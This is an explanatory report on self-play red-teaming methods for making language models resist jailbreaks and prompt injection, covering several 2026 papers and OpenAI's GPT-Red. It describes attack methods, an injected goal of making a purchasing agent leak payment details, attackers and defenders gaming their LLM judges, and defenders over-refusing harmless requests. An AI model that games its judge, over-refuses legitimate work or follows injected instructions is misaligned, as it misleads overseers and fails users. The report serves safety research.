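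The advantage of self-play is uneven, though. When both methods included supervised training, the defender-only version did as well as self-play or very slightly better on DAN in four of the five models. Self-play's clearest gains were on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. The test's disguised prompts were not among those seeds, but they may still resemble the defender's training data more than attacks from elsewhere do.

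Jaques's talk credits the method with up to a 95% decrease in harmful outputs. Reductions of this size come from plain harmful requests, which the models already refused most of the time. On one such test, Llama 3.1 8B went from 6.3% harmful replies to 0.3%. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests the same model went from 67.5% to 21.4%, a large improvement that still leaves more than one in five attacks working. (The "provably" in the talk's title refers to a theorem about the game's equilibrium, which training need not reach.)

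Tests with adaptive attackers are closer to what a deployed model faces. PAIR uses a language model to read each reply and revise the request. The share of harmful requests on which it succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

In the X-Teaming test of 50 harmful behaviours, the attacker got harmful help with 38 (76%) before training and 33 (66%) after, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate fell from 88% to 80%. One likely reason the attacks still succeeded so often is that a round of Self-RedTeam ends after a single reply, so the defender gets no practice at recognizing a harmful purpose that emerges over several messages.

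A defender might also have learned to satisfy WildGuard without becoming safer. The adaptive tests are some evidence against this, because they used other judges. Liu and colleagues also trained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and that model beat the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 safety measures.

After Self-RedTeam training, the Qwen models refused only slightly more harmless requests. Qwen2.5-14B answered 96.9% of WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking harmless requests, down from 99.2%. For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, an existing defence that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations. It made Llama 3.1 8B very resistant to attack, but the model went from answering 92.4% of the harmless requests in a test called XSTest to answering 0.4%. Self-RedTeam mainly weakened the models' ability to follow precise instructions, for example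 about length or format. On one measure of this, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 80.4% to 74.3%, although its scores on knowledge tests barely changed.

Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training because the model has to write attacks during training. For Llama 3.1 8B, this meant 2 hours 43 minutes instead of 1 hour 51 minutes on four high-end processors. When both methods included supervised training, self-play took almost the same time as defender-only training on Llama and about 15% longer on Qwen2.5-7B. The extra computing time is a minor objection to self-play for models of this size.

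### Training the attacker first

Self-RedTeam starts training the attacker and defender at the same time. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that this can go badly when the two are separate models. They explain that blocking a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one, so the defender soon wins nearly every round.

This is a particular problem for the AdvGRPO algorithm, which compares attempts within a group. The attacker writes eight prompts for the same harmful goal, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the defender refuses all eight and they all score zero, none scores above the average, and neither side learns from the harm score.

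Their solution is a curriculum in which the attacker first trains alone for 200 steps against a frozen copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The attacker and a trainable defender then take turns, starting with the attacker. Each trains for ten steps while the other stays fixed, for up to 500 steps in all.

GPT-4.1 is also the judge. It grades each reply from 0 to 10 for how closely it serves the harmful goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

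A = a(c + d) / 200

A reply with grades of 10, 8 and 6 gives the attacker a reward A of 0.7 and the defender 1 − A, or 0.3. A refusal is graded a = 0, so the defender receives 1. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and for these its reward is a × d / 100, so a vague or irrelevant answer earns little.

The attacker gets a separate score for the prompt, based on whether it sticks to the goal, follows the assigned strategy and is coherent, so the attacker can learn even while every attack fails. The algorithm normalizes each type of score separately before combining them, for much the same reason that Self-RedTeam separates the roles.

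Bullwinkel and colleagues also had to anticipate and block two ways of cheating the judge. In longer conversations, the attacker sometimes began answering the harmful question itself, so a simple program gives its prompt a score of zero when the text is laid out like an answer. Another check gives the defender zero if it replies to an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, which might confuse the judge.

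Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B, and their measurements of the untrained model nearly agree on the tests below, so their results can be roughly compared. The AdvGRPO column gives results for the defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker.

| Test of Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam, before → after | AdvGRPO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
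| Harmful replies, DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| Answers to harmless requests, XSTest | 94.8% → 96.0% | 95.6% → 93.6% |
| Answers to suspicious-looking harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 99.2% → 97.9% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

AdvGRPO's defender resisted WildJailbreak's attacks much better than Self-RedTeam's, but did no better on DAN and refused more harmless requests that looked suspicious. It may refuse more of these because it only sees harmless requests in their plain form during training, whereas Self-RedTeam's attacker disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The AdvGRPO paper's figures for Self-RedTeam come from the paper on AdvGame, another method with two separate models. Those figures are worse than the ones in this table on DAN (36.6%) and XSTest (82.8%), but slightly better on WildJailbreak's attacks (41.1%) and its harmless requests (98.4%).

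Training against a stronger attacker seems to make the defender safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests that look suspicious. The defender gave harmful replies to 21.2% of WildJailbreak's attacks when the attacker had 14 billion parameters, and to 31.7% when it had 7 billion. With the smaller attacker, however, the defender answered more of the suspicious-looking harmless requests (95.6%). Each figure comes from a single training run.

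Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a smaller experiment three times to test the parts of their method. With the full method, an average of 21.8% of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded, compared with 32.1% without the attacker's early training. But the results without that stage had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so three runs are too few to measure how much it helps. The argument for the curriculum depends more on the mechanism than on these numbers.

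Training also made the attackers much stronger. Given up to five turns, the 14-billion-parameter attacker got harmful help from GPT-4.1 on 60% of HarmBench goals before training and 91% after. Models with their refusals removed were mostly poor attackers (one succeeded only 13.5% of the time over several turns), so willingness to attack is not enough. But the defenders in the table trained only against single-message attacks, and the team tested them on fixed collections of prompts, so the results don't show how well they would resist an attacker like X-Teaming.

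### Replaying past failures

A defender that trains only on the latest attacks may forget how to resist earlier ones, much as the program that learned scissors to beat paper loses to rock again. Self-play in games deals with this by keeping old opponents. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that attacked KataGo) describes Safety Self-Play, a method that keeps old failures instead and has one model play both attacker and defender.

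A judge grades each reply from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for full compliance with the harmful request. The attacker's reward is (grade − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − grade)/4, so the two always add up to 1. If the defender's reward falls below a set threshold, the attack goes into a pool. A second pool stores harmful goals for which the attacker failed to find a good attack. Each later batch mixes fresh rounds with cases from the pools, which the method picks by a priority score:

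priority = (1 − reward) + c √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here the reward is what the model earned on this case last time, n is how often the case has come up again, N is the number of cases in the pool, and c sets the weight of the second part. The first part raises the score of cases the model did badly on, while the second raises the score of those that have come up less often. With 100 cases in the pool and c set to 0.5, a case with a reward of 0.2 that has come up again eight times scores about 1.16. A case with a reward of 0.5 that hasn't come up again scores about 1.57, so the model practises on it first, even though its failure was milder. Once the model does well enough on a case, the case leaves the pool.

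Wang and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful goals, and PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.4% to 2.4%. It fell to 5.5% without the replay pool, and to 4.5% with a pool but no priority formula. Self-play without replay therefore removed most of the failures, and replay more than halved the rest.

These figures are not comparable with Self-RedTeam's, although they look far better. Before any training, Liu and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 30.5% against the same model, while Wang and colleagues measured 80.4%. The two teams used different judges and different sets of harmful goals, and these choices evidently affect the measured success rate as much as many defences do. The Safety Self-Play results also contain an inconsistency. The success rate of one attack on another model, Vicuna-7B, is 5.1% in the main results but 10.1% in the comparison of the method's parts.

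Safety Self-Play also trains only on harmful goals and gives refusal the best grade, so the defender's reward doesn't discourage it from refusing everything. After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 25.3% of the safe requests in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Four other defences refused between 29.6% and 36.2%, but the comparison omits the model before training, so it doesn't show how many of these refusals the training caused. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO, which both train on harmless requests, changed the same model's MMLU score by less than half a percentage point.

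### Newer designs

Other methods from 2026 change which models are trained or how they are trained. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge alongside the attacker and defender, on the grounds that a fixed judge becomes unreliable as the other two improve. This could help prevent the kind of cheating that Bullwinkel and colleagues had to block by hand. But a rising score might then come from a change in the judge, so a developer would need a separate, fixed judge to measure progress. *MAGIC* (2026) gives the attacker and defender separate weights so that one model isn't trained toward opposing goals, and *DACE* (2026) rewards a wider range of attacks. In OpenAI's GPT-Red, one attacker trains against many defenders at once.

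*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) moves the contest from conversations to agents that use tools. Its attacker must construct a whole task, including the user's request and the tool set-up, and the defender's actions count as well as its words. For the purchasing agent, a round might involve a request for lamps, a supplier's page and a working payment tool. The task must also be valid, because a defender learns nothing useful from a purchase that no agent could complete within the rules.

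## What does game theory promise, and why does training fall short?

Some of these methods come with a game theory argument about how the contest should end. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* presents a theorem that if the attacker and defender in Self-RedTeam's game reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

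### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns a simplified game. The attacker writes a prompt x, the defender writes a reply y, and a judge gives the pair a score r(x, y). An unsafe reply scores −1. A safe reply scores between 0 and 1, depending on how helpful it is, and a refusal scores 0 because it is safe but useless. The attacker chooses a strategy A to make the average score low, and the defender chooses a strategy D to make it high. The objective is therefore

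min over A, max over D, of E[r(x, y)]

where E is the average over the prompts and replies that the two strategies produce. The game is zero-sum, because whatever one side gains the other loses.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but one prompt still draws an unsafe reply. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1. At an equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the average score must already be −1. But then the defender could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything. Since it could gain by changing its strategy alone, the players weren't at an equilibrium.

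The proof is sound, but it assumes that the players have reached an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that training reaches one. A defender can stop improving because its current attacker has stopped finding new attacks. KataGo's self-play showed no sign of a weakness until an outside attacker found the ring attack. In Self-RedTeam's training, the share of harmless replies settled near 100%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the defender is close to the safe equilibrium. However, the five finished models still gave harmful replies to between 21% and 54% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

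The theorem also defines safety by the judge's score, so a harmful reply that the judge mistakes for a harmless one counts as safe.

Finally, the attacker must be able to send any prompt, because the proof relies on it switching to the one prompt that works. A trained attacker can send only prompts it has learned to write. Self-RedTeam narrows the choice further by rewarding the attacker for following a format and keeping the seed prompt's purpose. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as soft versions of fixed limits on which strategies are allowed. On that reading, the guarantee covers only attackers who stay within the limits, which criminals have no reason to do.

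A smaller gap is that the theorem treats the defender as giving one fixed reply to each prompt, while language models usually choose their words partly at random. With random replies, the proof shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. A defender that answered a prompt unsafely 40% of the time and perfectly 60% of the time would average 0.2 on it. This could be part of an equilibrium if the attacker never sent that prompt.

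### A small game with disguised prompts

The following game is invented for this report. Suppose the attacker can send harmful or harmless prompts, and disguises the harmful ones so well that the defender can't tell them from the harmless ones. The table gives the defender's score under two sets of rewards. The simple rewards follow the theorem, with 0 for every refusal. The others are Self-RedTeam's rewards when its harm and refusal terms both equal 1.

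| Prompt | Defender's choice | Simple rewards | Self-RedTeam's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answers | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful | Refuses | 0 | +2 |
| Harmless | Answers | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

Under the simple rewards, if the defender ever answers, the attacker does best by sending only harmful prompts, and then the defender does best by refusing. In every equilibrium, the defender therefore refuses everything, which makes it completely safe but useless. In one equilibrium, the attacker sends harmful prompts half the time. Answering would then earn an average reward of 0, the same as refusing, so the defender gains nothing by answering.

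Self-RedTeam's rewards lead to a different equilibrium, where one third of the attacker's prompts are harmful and the defender answers one third of all prompts. With that mix of prompts, the defender earns the same on average by answering as by refusing. If the defender answers a share p of prompts, it earns an average of 2 − 4p on a harmful prompt and 2p on a harmless one, and these are equal when p is one third. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, even though the defender helps with a third of the harmful prompts and refuses two thirds of the harmless ones.

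This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the text of a prompt determines whether a reply is safe. In the small game, identical prompts can have different purposes, and so can real requests. A question about a flaw in a web server might come from the person who maintains the server or from somebody who wants to break in.

In actual training, about half of the prompts are harmful, well above one third, so a defender that can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones should always refuse. If it recognizes each kind correctly 80% of the time, its best strategy is to refuse whatever looks harmful and answer the rest, so it helps with 20% of the harmful prompts and refuses 20% of the harmless ones. If its accuracy is below two thirds, it should refuse everything. More rounds of play reduce these errors only if they make the defender better at recognizing harm.

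### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) raises two objections to Self-RedTeam. The first is that the theorem's game has equilibria with very different defenders. At one extreme, the defender refuses everything, and the attacker sends only prompts for which no other reply would score above 0. At the other, an ideal defender handles every harmful prompt safely and gives the best possible help with everything else. Against this defender, the attacker does best by sending only harmful prompts, so the score is again 0. A developer therefore can't tell from the equilibrium score which defender training has produced.

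This criticism of the theorem is fair, but it is weaker against the method, since Self-RedTeam also makes the attacker write harmless prompts and penalizes the defender for refusing them. Liu and colleagues make willingness to answer harmless requests one of the limits on the defender's strategies, so they build usefulness into the game instead of deriving it from the equilibrium argument.

The other objection concerns the use of one network for both roles. La Malfa and colleagues write the combined update to the shared weights as the average of

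r(x, y) × [∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the network gives reply y to prompt x, and π(x) is the probability that it writes prompt x as the attacker. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. If the defender resists an attack and r is positive, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack works and r is negative, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely.

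Both changes act on the same weights. La Malfa and colleagues argue that they collide, so the model stops looking for attacks that it can't already handle. They call this self-consistency. Suppose a defender update moves the weights a small distance η in a direction d, and the attacker would improve fastest in a direction a. The attacker's objective then changes by roughly

η (a · d)

The product a · d is positive if the two directions point broadly the same way and negative if they are opposed. When it is negative, each improvement to the network's defence also makes it a worse attacker.

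This shows that the roles can interfere with each other, but only experiments can show how much they do. An attacker with its own weights would also learn to avoid attacks that fail. The derivation also leaves out the instructions that tell the network which role it is playing, which let one network behave differently in each role. With different instructions, the directions a and d might be almost unrelated.

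La Malfa and colleagues tested Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. The largest adapter they trained for Qwen2.5-14B adds about 2% to the model's size. They gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to disguise and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. The table shows how many attacks worked.

| Attacker | Target | 3-billion-parameter models | 7-billion-parameter models |
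|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original Qwen model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Original Qwen model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS defender | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The attacks on the original models are the more informative test because both attackers faced the same target. A high score in the cross-play results (bottom two rows) could come from a strong attacker or a weak defender. The differences are probably too large to be due to chance, so the ABS attackers seem stronger at these sizes.

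However, self-consistency may not be the reason. The ABS attacks were much longer, averaging 233 word fragments against 59 for the 3-billion-parameter models. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the results, the smaller Self-RedTeam attacker also often produced advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack. A model that fails in this way may be too small to learn two jobs at once.

The defenders' results fit that explanation. At 3 billion parameters, the ABS defender did better than Self-RedTeam's on all seven measures of resistance to harmful requests, but at 14 billion, Self-RedTeam's did better on five of the seven. If shared weights were a basic flaw, Self-RedTeam's disadvantage should have persisted in the larger model.

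The reported baselines also conflict. La Malfa and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam's 3-billion-parameter defender gave harmful replies to 88.5% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 53.9%. The ABS defender's 72.1% is better than the first figure but much worse than the second. Whether ABS preserves helpfulness is also uncertain. Its 7-billion-parameter defender answered 91.5% of XSTest's harmless requests according to one table and 88.4% according to another, while the original model answered 91.2%. In some ABS runs, the model also collapsed completely and produced strings of exclamation marks.

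Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using one model as both attacker and defender. Two models would need about twice the memory, and a model that attacks itself trains on its own weaknesses rather than an outside attacker's habits. But their data also contain some of the best evidence that the two roles interfere with each other. When Llama 3.1 8B played the attacker, it refused to write 25.3% of its attacks, whereas the Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. They attribute this to Llama's general tendency to refuse too much.

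That can't be the whole explanation. The Llama model with its refusals removed had refused almost nothing before training, but it refused to write 7.2% of its attacks during self-play. It probably learned to refuse while playing the defender and then did the same as the attacker. This interference weakened the attacker, but the model's defence still improved greatly.

### The case against a zero-sum game

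Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also object to shared weights, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is itself unsafe to deploy. Liu and colleagues accept that the attacking role needs safeguards. They suggest instructing models to refuse to write attacks, running classifiers on inputs and outputs, and controlling access to the trained models.

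Paulus and colleagues object mainly to the zero-sum score. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a safe redirection nor a helpful answer. Gibberish is much easier to elicit than harmful help, so the attacker may learn little else, and the defender will get little practice against serious attacks.

The AdvGame method gives the attacker its own goal. On a harmful seed, the attacker wins if the defender complies. On a harmless seed, it wins if the defender deflects by giving safe related information instead of the help requested. The defender has the opposite goals. To win, the attacker has to make one kind of request look like the other. Neither side benefits from producing gibberish.

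The gibberish argument applies less directly to Self-RedTeam, because its judge would presumably label nonsense as harmless and not a refusal. Nonsense in reply to a harmful prompt would then score 0 for both sides, so the attacker would still score higher by eliciting harmful help, which earns it 2 points. Nonsense in reply to a harmless prompt would earn the defender full marks. The more likely danger is therefore a defender that writes poor answers, which is consistent with the fall in conversational quality when Liu and colleagues trained without supervised examples.

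AdvGame trains the attacker and defender as separate models. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two replies to each. A judge picks the better reply to each prompt, and the defender learns from these pairs. The judge then compares the two prompts by how well they did against the defender's better replies, and the attacker learns from that comparison. If w is the winner of a pair and l the loser, the quantity that training reduces is

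−log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π is the probability under the current model and π₀ the probability under the original one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the model is held to its original behaviour. The quantity falls as the model makes winners more likely and losers less likely than they were originally. The prompts and replies come from a running average of recent versions of each model, which makes training steadier.

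Paulus and colleagues also show that their game has exactly one equilibrium. They argue that the defender has a single best reply to each prompt, whatever the attacker's strategy, and that the attacker then has a single best response to this defender. But this argument holds only if each prompt reveals whether its purpose is harmful. In the small game above, the defender's best reply depends on how often the attacker's purpose is harmful, so the argument would fail there.

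The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, using Paulus and colleagues' measurements. The first four rows show the share of harmful requests that succeeded. GCG uses access to a model's weights to search for a string of characters, often unreadable, that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
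| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker, up to ten attempts | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| Answers to suspicious-looking harmless requests | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

AdvGame's defender is much safer on every test except GCG, which uses unreadable attacks that Paulus and colleagues didn't train against. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are less impressive. AdvGame cut successful attacks on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but 42.0% of the DAN jailbreaks still worked, compared with 32.3% against Self-RedTeam. The model also answered only 69.9% of the harmless requests that look suspicious, down from 98.8%.

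The new game should not be credited with all of the improvement, because AdvGame also had a larger judge and up to about 60 times as much computing time as Self-RedTeam. AdvGame could use 16 processors for up to 48 hours, whereas Self-RedTeam trained its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in about three hours on four processors of the same type.

Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. On WildJailbreak, the share of successful attacks rose from 8.5% with the full method to 16.6% when the attacker learned only to produce the right format. It rose to 30.8% when the judge scored replies individually, and to 49.5% without the running average. Training the attacker to attack better helped, but how the judge scored replies and how stable training was mattered more.

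The version closest to a direct comparison with Self-RedTeam uses separate models and the new goals, but with numerical scores and GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. That version's defender gave harmful replies to 22.3% of WildJailbreak's attacks, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. On HarmBench the rates were closer, at 14.9% and 16.8%. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO training unstable, but Bullwinkel and colleagues later got steady results from it with AdvGRPO.

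### Attackers that repeat themselves

Even a well-designed game does little good if the attacker keeps using the same tactic. Liu and colleagues measured this mode collapse by having GPT-4o assign each of about 250 attacks from late in training to one of 35 known tactics. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used a single tactic, surrounding the request with a detailed context, in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%.

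They summarized the spread as an effective number of tactics, 2 to the power H, where

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and p is the share of attacks that use each tactic. Four equally common tactics give H = 2 and an effective number of 4. The attacker trained alone had an effective number of 1.9, and the self-play attacker had 4.6. Self-play clearly delays the collapse, but five tactics still accounted for about 99% of its attacks. The method also can't detect a new tactic, because GPT-4o had to choose from a fixed list.

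Liu and colleagues also argue that the self-play attacks are new, because they have high perplexity under the original model. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The self-play attacks scored 24.74, against a baseline of 8.62. However, the paper describes the baseline in one place as the score of the attacker trained alone and in another as the score of the untrained model. Odd wording can also raise perplexity, even when the idea is not new.

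Varied attacks may matter less for training a defender than one would expect. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play, the attacks were less varied than with any other method they measured. Yet the resulting Qwen2.5-14B defender resisted disguised harmful requests almost as well as the one trained with private reasoning.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that narrow attacks hurt their defender. Their attackers settled on a few ways of framing requests, which may explain the defender's weaker results on DAN. The researchers tried two existing remedies that encourage a model to keep its word choice unpredictable. One helped slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the wording varied, but the main strategy stayed the same. An attacker can phrase one trick in thousands of ways, so rewarding varied wording doesn't give it a reason to look for another.

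They propose, but didn't test, a reward for strategies that differ from earlier attempts, several sets of instructions for the attacker, and jailbreaks from outside sources. OpenAI also wants its attacker to find different ways to reach the same goal, which is partly why it trains the attacker against many defenders. A developer can watch for collapse by tracking the share of attacks that use the most common tactic, and by testing the defender on attacks written in a different style from those in training.

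### Wins that depend on a mistaken judge

The attacker's reward is only as accurate as the judge that assigns it. Suppose that 1% of an attacker's prompts work and that the judge mistakes 2% of the failures for successes. In 1,000 attempts, the attacker will have 10 real successes and about 20 false ones, so about two thirds of the rewarded attacks didn't work. As the defender improves, real successes become rarer but the judge's mistakes don't, so the attacker increasingly learns to exploit those mistakes.

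Ambiguous tasks have the same effect. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender. It kept winning, but the share of its rewrites that kept the seed's purpose fell to about 60%, so many of its wins came from changing the task. OpenAI warns that in tests on AI agents, an attacker can cheat by editing parts of the situation that a real outsider couldn't reach. For the purchasing agent, a threat model might allow changes only to one supplier's page. An attacker that rewrote the payment tool's response would win the round without revealing anything about that threat.

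To deal with this, OpenAI checks each attack with programs and language models and gives invalid attacks a reward of zero. It also scores the two sides separately, checking whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender finished its original task. These checks remove many false wins, but the language models that check validity can make mistakes.

A judge that compares replies may be safer than one that scores them one at a time. When Paulus and colleagues switched AdvGame to a judge that scored each reply separately, both the attacker and the defender appeared to do better in validation, where a different judge gave the scores, but the defender was less safe and less useful on outside tests. One likely reason is that a trick that raises every score gives no advantage when both replies being compared use it. If scores rise during training while results on outside tests get worse, that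 is a strong sign that a model is exploiting its judge.

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam against adaptive attacks, using judges that had no part in its training. A HarmBench classifier judged PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o judged X-Teaming. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks through repeated small changes. Its success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 55.5% to 33.6% after Self-RedTeam training.

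They also point to four tests whose creators had already labelled the prompts as harmful or harmless. This is weaker evidence, because the labels cover only the prompts, and a classifier still has to decide whether the model's replies were safe. Not every model improved on all four tests, either. Llama's rate of safe replies on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

Other teams' measurements are a better check. Liu and colleagues reported that self-play cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful replies by about 43%, both on WildJailbreak's disguised requests and on DAN. Paulus and colleagues tested the released version of the same model on WildJailbreak, with GPT-4o as the judge, and measured a similar fall. La Malfa and colleagues measured a smaller fall, from 89.7% to 72.6%. All three teams found an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

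The results on DAN are less consistent. La Malfa and colleagues found a fall from 61.3% to 42.3%, but Paulus and colleagues found no change from 36.3%. A developer who relied on a single judge could conclude that self-play had removed almost a third of these failures or that it had done nothing.

### Safety gained by refusing

The small game predicts that a defender will over-refuse when it can't reliably recognize harm. In Self-RedTeam, some of the extra safety seems to come from this kind of caution. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with defender-only training, using supervised examples in both. In all five models, the self-play defender answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests.

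Self-play reduced Qwen2.5-14B's harmful replies by a further 13 percentage points and its answers to harmless requests by only about 2. The defender must therefore have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since more caution alone would have reduced answers to harmless requests by more. The trade-off was worse for the Llama model with its refusals removed, where self-play reduced harmful replies from 43.2% to 24.0% but also reduced answers to harmless requests from 89.4% to 80.6%.

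Results also vary between checkpoints, the saved copies of a model. Across eight checkpoints of that Llama model, the share of harmless requests answered had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the fewest harmful replies might unknowingly pick one that refuses too many harmless requests.

The usual remedies for over-refusal are to include harmless prompts in training and to reward useful answers, but AdvGame did both and its Llama defender still refused many harmless requests. A developer who tests only plainly worded requests can also miss the problem. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by self-play without private reasoning, it refused almost half of the suspicious-looking harmless requests in WildJailbreak, yet it answered 98.5% of the plainly worded ones in XSTest, up from 92.4% before training.

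## What did self-play find at the scale of a frontier model?

Self-RedTeam, AdvGRPO and AdvGame trained small, openly available models, and their attackers could only send chat messages. In July 2026 OpenAI published an account of GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained mainly to hijack agents that browse the web, read email and write code. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

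### Turning ordinary tasks into contests

OpenAI built most of the contests from tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills. Suppose the task is to buy six desk lamps. When the purchasing agent opens a supplier's page, the training program pauses it and gives GPT-Red the employee's request, the original page and a goal, such as getting the agent to send the company's payment details to an outsider. GPT-Red rewrites one designated part of the page, and the agent continues from the same point with the altered version. OpenAI can therefore turn any new kind of task in its normal training into another contest between attacker and defender.

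The threat model limits GPT-Red to a single tool response or a few files that carry no special authority. In a direct prompt injection, it can edit one lower-ranked message. It can't change how the search tool works or edit the file where a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. OpenAI enforces these limits with validity checks that give illegitimate attacks no reward. Some tasks also restrict an attack's length or format.

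Because OpenAI scores the two sides separately, an attack can fail without the defender winning. Suppose the purchasing agent becomes suspicious of the page and gives up. The attacker has gained nothing, but the defender has also failed, because nobody has bought the lamps. GPT-Red therefore can't win by making the defender useless, which was the danger that Paulus and colleagues saw in a zero-sum score. The defender can't do well by refusing to work, either. (The direct prompt injections are simpler, and often do have one winner and one loser.)

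### Trial runs against the defender

GPT-Red can test a draft attack on the defender a limited number of times and revise it before submitting a final version, which is the only one that counts. After a trial run, it sometimes gets a full record of what the defender did, and often the probability that the defender gave to each word fragment. These probabilities can reveal progress even when a draft fails. If one draft raises the chance of a forbidden payment from 0.01% to 2%, the defender almost certainly still won't make the payment, but the increase shows which draft to build on.

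OpenAI measured how much an attacker with no special training benefits when it can learn from earlier attempts. The test used IH-Challenge, a set of tasks in which a lower-ranked message is meant to make a model break a higher-ranked instruction. The attacker made either independent attempts or the same number in sequence, where it could learn from each reply. It broke the defender on more tasks when it worked in sequence, and the advantage was clearest with many attempts.

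A criminal can also revise a failed attack, but usually can't see the defender's probabilities or replay the same situation. GPT-Red's success rates therefore come from a better-informed attacker than most products will face. This advantage helps developers find weaknesses, but it makes the rates a poor estimate of the danger from outsiders.

### Why one defender led to narrow attacks

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the attacker trained against a single defender and often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained it against many defenders at once and found that models highly resistant to different types of attack were especially useful.

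A small example shows why this should help. Suppose an attacker has three tricks, and each of three defenders is immune to a different one. The other two tricks each work half the time. Against a single defender, the attacker can win half its rounds by repeating one working trick, so it gains nothing by learning another. Against all three defenders, repeating one trick wins only a third of the rounds. The attacker can get back to a half by first testing which tricks work on its current opponent, so the reward favours variety even without a separate bonus for it. If one trick worked on every defender, the attacker could collapse to repeating it again, so the defenders need different strengths.

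OpenAI tested this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replaying the attacks it had found against each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so GPT-Red had apparently adapted at least some of them to its opponent. But an attack may fail on a different model because of its wording, so directly comparing the variety of attacks after training with one defender and with nine would have given stronger evidence.

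University researchers have since found independent evidence that variety matters more than volume. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes their experiment with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

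The researchers retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with three attacks that neither had seen. They used 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model. The strongest attack hijacked the version trained on PISmith's larger collection on 19 tasks and the version trained on RL-Hammer's on 11. With so few tasks, chance could produce a gap this large, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

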